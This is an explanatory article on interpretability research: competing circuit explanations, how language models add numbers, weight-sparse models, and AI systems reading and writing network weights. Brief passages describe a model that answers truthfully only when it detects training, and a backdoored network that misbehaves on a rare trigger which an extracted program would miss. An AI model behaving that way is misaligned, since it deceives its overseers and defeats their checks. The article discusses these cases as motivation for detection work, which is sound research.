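An explanation that passes every test may have rivals that also pass. For example, XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and two different programs can compute it. One computes "*x* or *y*" and "*x* and *y*", and outputs 1 if only the first is true. The other computes "*x* but not *y*" and "*y* but not *x*", and outputs 1 if either is true.

| *x* | *y* | *x* or *y* | *x* and *y* | *x* but not *y* | *y* but not *x* | XOR |
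|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The programs give the same outputs but use different intermediate variables, so looking inside the network should show which program it runs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to try every possibility. Their example network computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

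They first looked for circuits that compute XOR correctly on their own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, consistent with its activity and with the gates before it. Each circuit had 536 such readings on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate programs. They used the same kind of swap between inputs as Gupta and colleagues to check whether the network's output changed as each program's did. Both programs passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their variables to neurons.

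Méloux and colleagues call this problem non-identifiability, a term from statistics that means the evidence doesn't single out one explanation. The problem got worse in larger networks, with the median number of circuit-based explanations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from noise added in training), so a test has few chances to rule out an explanation. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, at least up to four gates. But the problem also appears in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

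Studies of language models have also found several circuits for one behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes guarantees of stability. It is still unclear whether different circuits implement different algorithms.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All the circuits continued a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, but the tokens ranged from rare to common. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared gave at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.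 The researchers concluded that the circuits were different samples of one mechanism. To check their tests, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

Other results are less reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis in defensible ways, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable in function. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups that a study would report for a language model's answers. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

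### Deciding when two explanations are the same

If several explanations pass, researchers need a way to tell real rivals from different descriptions of the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so their method samples them by altering parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour. The resulting variants should still run the same algorithm. They tested the method on six RASP programs.

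The method then measures how often a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. If the two networks run the same algorithm, this should happen only about half the time, and the score is near 1. If it always happens, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva applied this to GPT-2 and Pythia models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. The models ranged from about 85 million to nearly 3 billion parameters, so researchers might be able to study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one in the same family.

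The method doesn't reveal what the shared algorithm is. It also needs an existing circuit to identify the parts that are safe to alter, so an unreliable circuit could make the score unreliable.

### When any faithful program will do

Méloux and colleagues discuss the practical reply that an explanation need not be unique if it serves its purpose. This reply is strongest when the purpose is to replace the network, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, because how the network worked no longer matters once the program runs in its place. The program that MIPS extracted has been proved to add ten-bit numbers correctly, and the proof would hold even if the network had used another method. By this standard, ARC's hand-built network is a success, because it does the same task more accurately than the network that ARC can't explain.

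But someone has to be able to check the program. A program for addition or sorting can be checked against an exact definition of the right answer. Most of what a language model does has no such definition, so the program can only be checked against the network's own behaviour, which it has to match on every input that will matter in use. Rival programs that agree on all the test inputs can disagree on others, as happened with the Discrete Transformer's formula for remainders.

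The reply fails when the network stays in use and people rely on the explanation to edit the network or predict what it will do in new situations. ARC wants explanations for prediction. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its executive director, Paul Christiano, writes that he hopes to use them to predict when a model's accuracy will deteriorate, for example because it gives true answers only when it detects signs that it is in training. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding such explanations is practical.

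The difference between replacing a network with a program and using the program to describe the network is clearest when the network has hidden behaviour. Suppose a network misbehaves only when a rare trigger appears, and researchers extract a program that matches it only on ordinary inputs. Running the program instead of the network removes the misbehaviour, but researchers who keep the network and trust the program as a description of it will miss the problem.

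## Algorithms found inside language models

Nobody has decompiled a whole language model, so researchers look for the mechanism behind one behaviour at a time. Addition is the best-studied case. It has an exact definition and a well-known algorithm, which makes it a fair test of whether training on text produces algorithms.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. All three models read each of these numbers as a single token. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of the sums right, Pythia 77.2 and Llama 98.0.

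The small networks that learned modular addition placed numbers on circles. The language models do this too, but they also place numbers along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the vector for a number using nine quantities: the number itself, and its cosine and sine on each of four circles. A full turn of these circles takes 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps respectively, which suits decimal numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the arrangement a generalised helix. The table gives the positions for 36 + 59 as fractions of a turn.

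| Steps per turn | 36 | 59 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 |

In every row, the first two positions add up to the third if we ignore full turns. The number 195 has the same four positions as 95, so they differ only in their position on the straight line.

To test whether the helix is used in addition, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number. They overwrote that number's vector with the fitted helix for the right number and measured how much the right answer's score rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21. Copying in the right number's full vector raised it by 8.34, and a general-purpose summary with as many dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. On three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the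 general-purpose summary did better than the helix, so the model probably stores more about numbers than the helix captures.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices of both numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into a score for the answer. Only 20 of the 448 heads produced 84 per cent of the effect of all the heads, and the model still completed 80 per cent of the prompts with 1 per cent of the neurons working normally.

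Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, but they could not find the step in which the MLPs combine two helices into one. They suspect that this step uses the same trigonometric identities as in the small networks, where researchers still dispute how it works. A program written from their account would have named variables but no formula for the addition. They found weaker evidence for the sum's helix in Llama than in the other two models, and they accept that the clock may be one of several methods the models use together.

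### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined individual neurons in similar models and found many partial rules. It covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers up to 1,000, mainly in Llama 3 8B. In the middle and late layers, which compute the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough to achieve nearly all of the model's performance.

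The paper's running example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in layer 24 becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron adds a little to the scores, and 158 ends up with the highest score. An automatic test compared each neuron's activity with the activity expected under such rules. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91 per cent matched at least one type of rule.

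The researchers then switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. On problems where that type's rule applied, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. Accuracy stayed above zero because several unrelated rules support each answer. A shortage of rules didn't cause the model's mistakes, since the problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer less support.

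Nikankin and colleagues also tracked the rules through the training of Pythia-6.9B. The rules accumulated gradually, and they already explained most of the model's arithmetic at the earliest checkpoint that could do it well. Unlike in grokking, there was no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

The rule and helix accounts can be reconciled. A neuron that responds to even numbers uses a number's position on a circle that repeats every two numbers, and one that responds to a last digit uses its position on a circle that repeats every ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the model represents numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual neurons do with them. Neither account shows how these parts combine to compute a particular sum.

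### How an attribution graph works

Anthropic developed a method for tracing those connections. Neurons are hard to use as units for this because, with superposition, a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for a model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features that each read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. They trained it to reproduce the real MLP outputs while keeping few features active at a time.

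For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the substitute has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on a typical token. People label features by looking at the texts that activate them and the output tokens they make more likely.

The substitute is far from exact. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with it, the top prediction stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with at least 80 per cent confidence. For Haiku, the normalised error in reproducing the MLP outputs was 21.7 per cent.

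To study one prompt, the researchers correct the substitute model so that it gives exactly the original output on that prompt. They add error terms equal to whatever the features do not reproduce at each layer and position, and they fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original model.

It is also much easier to analyse, because the connections between features are now linear. Each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and error terms. For example, an earlier feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 contributes 1. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the answer. The error terms and attention weights are right for only one prompt, so every prompt needs its own graph.

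Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of arrows. Automatic pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explanation. A person then groups features that play similar roles. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by suppressing groups of features in that model and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

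### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths that run in parallel:

| | Rough path | Exact path |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One number near 36, one near 60 | One number ends in 6, one ends in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Late features combine the two results into 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

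Each path contains "lookup table" features, which respond to a combination such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Simple arithmetic shows why the model needs this intermediate step. Suppose a feature tried to detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Its input would be *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*), one part for each number, and it would be active when the total is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then:

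*u*(1) + *v*(4) + *u*(2) + *v*(3) > 0

The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four terms. At least one of these inputs must also be positive, so the feature would be wrongly active for a sum of 4 or 6.

The results of the interventions mostly matched the graph. When the researchers reversed the features for "ends in 6", the rough path hardly changed and the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the same last digit as 9 + 9. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than a number ending in 2, as 6 + 6 does, so the graph doesn't predict every detail.

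The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph for the answer showed the same two paths as before. Because a model's description of its algorithm can be wrong, researchers still need to extract the algorithm itself.

### An algorithm or many partial rules?

Ameisen and colleagues broadly agree with Nikankin and colleagues, describing several intermediate heuristics "rather than a coherent procedural program". They also see a resemblance to the helix account, in which separate calculations on each circle combine at the end. But some important features, such as one for results that start with 95, don't fit the circles.

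For two-digit sums, the two paths amount to a procedure a person could write down, which is to estimate the sum, find its last digit exactly, and choose the number closest to the estimate that ends in that digit. This always works if the estimate is off by less than 5. But it doesn't extend well to longer numbers, because the estimate for two ten-digit numbers would also have to be within 5 of a total in the billions. The school method handles numbers of any length by repeating the same small step for each digit.

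The program would not necessarily be short. A few lines of code could add up the contributions of 3,200 neurons, but nearly all the content would be in the table of rules. The heuristics in the sorting program that Friedman and colleagues extracted have the same problem on a smaller scale.

The best evidence for something more like an algorithm is that Haiku reuses its lookup features. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in academic citations. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature also helps predict the end times of measurements in an astronomical table.

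In "(4 + 5) * 3", the lookup features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but they also feed into the multiplication. Other features detect that the expression has another step and promote 27. In cases like this, the lookup features work like a subroutine that different parts of a program can call. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model detects that a citation or a table calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

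Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models contain compact, general circuits alongside cruder heuristics, so the useful question is which of them a model uses for a given task. Haiku seems to use a mixture for addition, with a memorised table for single digits, rough estimates, and a general method for using both.

A graph for one sum is still only a circuit. To describe all 10,000 sums at once, Ameisen and colleagues calculated the fixed connections between features, which don't depend on the prompt. Across the whole model, many of these connections are meaningless, because millions of features share the residual stream and even two that are never active together can have a strong connection. Once the researchers kept only the features active on addition problems, most of the connections made sense. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent in two-digit addition. The resulting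 description is closer to a program than any single graph, but it is very long for a task that takes a few lines of ordinary code.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the input tokens and the rest came from error terms, which nobody can interpret.

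The fixed attention weights leave a larger gap, because a graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. For the copying program that Huang and colleagues extracted, a graph would show the copied token arriving but not the comparison that found it. In 2025, an extension published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread began to trace how features determine attention. The circuits it finds are usually not simple, because the computation is spread over several heads.

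A graph can also be simpler than the model it describes. The researchers compared the cross-layer substitute with a version in which each feature writes to only one layer. On a prompt asking which country goes with Copenhagen, the single-layer version showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer, which is easier to read but hides the intermediate steps if the real model uses them. More generally, when the researchers disturbed the cross-layer substitute and the original model in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers.

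Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended the method, and describe their work on Neuronpedia. Other recent work looks for readable parts in the weights themselves instead of training a substitute for the activations. It does this either by changing how the model is trained or by splitting up the weights of a finished model.

### Language models with most weights at zero

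In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a single concept is less likely to be spread over many neurons.

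The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they held every other part of the model at its average value. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those from ordinary, dense models with the same loss on code. Removing just the circuit from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

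The circuit for closing a string needs only nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects opening quotes of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. In rough RASP, that is:

```
is_quote = (token is an opening quote)
kind     = 1 for a double quote, -1 for a single quote
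find     = select(is_quote, true, ==)
closing  = aggregate(find, kind)
```

If `closing` is positive, the model writes a double quote.

A second circuit determines whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted also takes an average, but it uses the start marker to convert the average to a count. This circuit lacks that step, so its estimate depends on the length of the text. For example, two open brackets among ten tokens give the same average as one among five.

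Gao and colleagues used this flaw to predict mistakes. When they made nested lists very long, the full model wrote one bracket where it needed two. They also put unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list, which made the model write two brackets instead of one. Very long nested lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

A third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place again. The induction head works similarly.

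These three circuits were chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Some are less isolated than the diagrams suggest. The four main components of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. Those in the bracket circuit have 283, and the simplified description omits other parts with 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues caution that holding parts at their average is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful. Drori, who later trained similar models, titled a 2026 post *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

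A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train a readable frontier model this way. They hope to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for the same patterns in stronger dense models.

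Another option is to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained the two with "bridges", which translate activations back and forth before every attention layer and MLP. To test a bridge, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of writing a single quote rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models. The results show that the sparse and dense models share particular variables, but not that they run the same program throughout.

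### Explaining one weight at a time

All the studies so far began with a chosen behaviour, such as adding two-digit numbers or closing a quote. Explaining one behaviour, however well, doesn't show how much of the whole model researchers could explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead picked individual nonzero weights at random from a model's MLPs and used text like the model's training data to study when each one matters.

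The automatic procedure sets one weight to zero and finds the positions in the text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then reads those passages and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to predict where the weight matters. One successful function returns true at the words "import" and "from".

To test a function, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the function returns true, and measure how much of the damage this avoids:

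recovery = 1 − (increase in loss with the weight kept only there) / (increase in loss with the weight removed everywhere)

If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004, and keeping it only at the predicted positions reduces that increase to 0.00004, the recovery is 0.9. To pass, a function must have a recovery of at least 0.75, and keeping the weight only at the other positions must recover at most 0.25. The function must also return true at no more than half of all positions, because one that always returned true would have perfect recovery.

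The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The "robust" column requires a reliably high average over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

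Without the repeated tests, the dense models would have looked much more readable than they are. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the robust test. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

Each explanation is a function, written in code, that predicts when a weight matters. It doesn't describe what the weight computes, so it isn't a piece of a decompiled program. Most functions check only the current token or its neighbours, and none tracks whether, for example, the token is inside an open string. A weight that tracked this would count as unexplained even if its purpose were simple. Still, the test can reveal structure that a neuron's label doesn't show. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues responds to numbers, and some of its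 nine input weights matter for single-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers.

### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Training a sparse model from scratch doesn't explain a model that people already use. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for sparse connections in a dense model that has already been trained. They approximate a weight matrix *W* by the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, that are mostly zeros. This creates a row of new units between the two matrices. Each unit reads a few of the inputs through *A* and writes to a few of the outputs through *B*. For example, a unit might compute the first input minus twice the third, then add three times the result to the second output. Given the inputs 4, 5 and 1, it would compute 4 − 2 × 1 = 2 and add 6 to the second output.

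The method chooses *A* and *B* to keep the outputs close to the original on typical inputs **h**, while limiting the number of nonzero entries:

minimise the average of ‖**h***W* − **h***AB*‖²

Researchers can then rank the units by their influence on a task and remove them one by one, as they do with features. Yan and colleagues first replaced single MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. At equal loss, their method used less than 1 per cent of the data needed to train a transcoder, and its circuits had fewer connections. They also split a matrix exactly into two dense factors. Circuits built from the dense factors needed more connections, so the advantage comes from the zeros and not just from adding intermediate units.

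The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small at once. Small errors accumulated, and the model's loss on new text was 3.90. They then retrained the nonzero entries without adding any connections, which reduced the loss to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but needed about 2.9 billion tokens of training text instead of 20.6 million. Only about 68 per cent of the weights were zero in this comparison, so it doesn't show that the method could match the much sparser models with the clearest circuits. Because of the retraining, the readable version is also no longer exactly the model they set out to explain.

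The units are easier to isolate than the entries of a dense matrix, but they don't yet form a program. Many units still affect one another through the MLPs' original nonlinear functions, and a unit with few connections may have no clear meaning. Yan and colleagues tested their circuits on four standard tasks. For one, comparing numbers, they ranked 9,208 units and interpreted six of the highest-ranked. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names.

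## AI systems that write and read network weights

In most of the studies so far, a person had to work out what each part of a network does, and this was the slowest step. AI systems might take over some of that work. On 2 November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September, could read, repair and write the weights of other networks by reasoning about what the weights compute, without any training procedure. The four MIT researchers call this weight-space programming.

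### Eight experiments with different rules

The MIT post covers eight experiments. In some, Astra received the weights as plain text and had to answer in a single reply without running code. In others, it could analyse the weights with Python or run the network a limited number of times. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) lists what each experiment allowed, and *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) sorts the experiments by the strength of their evidence. The table combines the two accounts.

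| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Weights as text | 1 for each of 4 networks | 4 right |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | Weights as text | 1 for each of 3 networks | 3 right |
| Name the language a small transformer writes | 7.2 million | Python, without running the network | 6 on 3 networks | 6 right |
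| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | 172,000 | Weights as text, a recording of one failure | 1 | Success rose from 0 to 100% |
| Write networks for three video games | 20,000 | Rules and source code of the game | 1 per game | Beat a trained network in one game |
| Write a network that plays Go on a small board | 1.5 million | Python, up to 50 runs of the network | 1 per budget of runs | With 50 runs, won 70–79% of games against a trained network of the same size |
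| Pick the more flattering of two language models | 270 million | Python, without running the models | 4 | 0 right |
| The same | 270 million | Python, attention patterns on chosen texts | 3 | 3 right |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 800 million | Python, up to 50 batches of test runs | 1 per budget of runs | Score rose from 7.9 to 48.1% |

Honnibal objects that the post's summary presents the last result alongside claims about reading raw weights, although the methods were quite different. Astra read raw weights without tools only in networks with at most 172,000 weights, and it used Python in every experiment on a language model.

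Maier points out that several results rest on very few attempts. For example, three correct choices between two models would happen by luck one time in eight. He also credits Takehi and colleagues with publishing every prompt, reply and piece of code, which let others check the work within days.

### Writing a network that plays Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into bricks. The experiment used a miniature version on a 10 × 10 grid. In one reply, Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays this version, and the network averaged 517 points over 1,000 games. The researchers also trained a network of the same design with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a standard method of learning from rewards. The trained network scored 25 after 500 million steps. In a second game, Asterix, the written and trained networks were about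 equal, and in a third, Seaquest, the trained one did better.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment, done at the Alan Turing Institute in a three-day sprint that began the day after the post appeared. Astra's three Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. The researchers also asked Astra for networks for two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. Those networks averaged 515 on both, while a network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either. Astra was therefore working from the game's code rather than recalling a network from its training data. Another group has reported a score of 679 for a well-tuned PPO network, which makes the comparison with PPO less impressive, though that group may have calculated scores differently.

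Only 815 of the written network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of these track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Its weights are in the hundreds, so even a small input turns a unit fully on or off.

Maier describes this as designing a program and compiling it into weights, and the history of earlier models supports this description. Goworek and colleagues asked each model for a strategy as Python code as well as for a network:

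| Model | Game | Score of its program | Score of its network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Breakout | 580 | About 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Asterix | 301 | About 15 |

These models could already write a good strategy but couldn't translate it into weights. Astra's networks score half to two thirds as high as its programs. So the new ability is the translation, which compilers such as Tracr already do mechanically for RASP programs.

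A larger test gave similar results. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) used 20 unpublished games and tested each network on levels that the model writing it had never seen. With a fixed network design, the best model's networks succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts, while Python programs by the four strongest models succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent. When those four models could design the networks themselves, their success rate rose to between 68 and 90 per cent. In these networks, 93 per cent of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann calls them "programs in network form", though his rules favoured such networks by forbidding the models to fit or search for weights.

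One reason to write a network instead of a program is that training could then improve it. But when Lehmann continued training the fixed-design networks with PPO, the first update destroyed most of their ability. Random changes of the same size did as much damage.

People train networks for many tasks that have no obvious program. Goworek and colleagues therefore asked Astra to write a classifier for handwritten digits without seeing any images. Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and other regions of ink, then matched them against several versions of each digit.

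| Method | Digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Astra's written networks, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Training a network of the same design | 96.7% |

Random guessing would give about 10 per cent, so Astra turned general knowledge of what digits look like into working weights. But a few lines of averaging code did much better because they used the data.

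### Turning the written network back into code

Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model from the same month, to decompile Astra's Breakout network into Python. Each model worked separately and had the weights, the network's design, and the game's rules and source code. The instructions allowed them to analyse the weights with Python but not to run the network or simulate the game. Nothing enforced these instructions, but another agent later checked that neither model had broken them.

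Opus 5.5 finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. Both of their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs and the network each averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games. The two models gave matching descriptions of what the units do, which also matched the design notes that Astra had supplied with the weights. Neither model found any connection to the bricks, which the network ignores.

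The models succeeded even when told nothing about the game. They also decompiled three weaker networks written by other models, including the networks' mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, which can't write a strong Breakout network itself, decompiled Astra's network just as accurately.

By match accuracy, this is better than the average that Huang and colleagues reached with ordinarily trained transformers. But the task was far easier, because a program existed before the weights did, and the weights still show its structure:

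| | Network written by Astra | Network trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 4% | Nearly all |
| Median size of the nonzero weights | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | Below 9 |

A reader can follow a handful of connections in the written network through units that are either on or off. The decompiler that Thurnherr and Riesen trained on Tracr networks had the same advantage. Goworek and colleagues report no attempt to decompile a network trained with PPO, so their perfect scores are little evidence of how well an AI agent would decompile one.

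### What the models read in trained networks

The game-naming experiment did use trained networks, and its result reproduced well. Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both systems' accuracy fell to chance, so the answers came from the weights.

However, the first layer reveals most of the answer. Each of its weights comes from an input for one grid cell and one kind of object, and the prompt labels these kinds, for example as "agent" or "obstacles". *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) uses a few lines of Python to measure the size of the 32 weights leaving each input and plots the results as a heatmap. In Breakout, the "agent" weights stand out along the bottom row, where the paddle moves, because inputs that are never active get no updates in training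 and keep their small starting weights. Goedecke argues that a person could name most of the games from these maps. Astra did the equivalent arithmetic without code, which is impressive, but it didn't have to trace the later layers.

To find out whether Astra could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that the MIT experiments hadn't used, and asked about each network three times:

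| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole | The nine holes, some of them dangerous, and the game's name | The agent has to whack a mole, not just step on it |
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it | The agent moves down past moving hazards to a target on the bottom row | The spaceship fires the hazards |
| The agent shoots up and down from the middle row | The targets above and below (in one run, also the shooting) | A missed shot wraps around the screen and can hit the agent |

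Astra called the asteroid game Frogger in all three runs, though its description was nearly right. It mostly missed the mechanics that a decompiled program would need, such as what each action does and when.

A single success can also be misleading. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, ran a much smaller open model once on each of three of the original games, and it named all three. Goworek and colleagues found that the same model was right in 50 of 132 attempts on the four games, which is above chance but far from reliable.

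Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar weakness with image classifiers. He gave Opus 5.5 the weights of networks with about 125,000 parameters as text, without tools or class names. The model's local calculations were accurate. For example, it correctly inferred from one network's stored statistics that training had lasted about three steps. It also recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of vehicles and animals, and found that the output weights separated the vehicles from the animals.

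Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to different outputs, which left the network's accuracy unchanged. Opus 5.5 still found the two groups in their new places but labelled the classes in their usual order, so it called the airplane output "bird". It also described another network as trained on animal photos, although that network classified satellite images with 99.6 per cent accuracy. Most of these results come from single runs, but they suggest that the model calculated what it could near the inputs and outputs, then filled in the meaning from familiar datasets.

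Models do better when they can use code to apply methods people have already developed. In the MIT experiment on small transformers, Astra multiplied weight matrices to identify the heads that copy earlier text, using a method that Elhage and colleagues had published. Its answers exactly matched measurements of the heads in all three networks. This is solid evidence about trained weights, but Astra identified only one known mechanism and didn't produce a program for the whole network.

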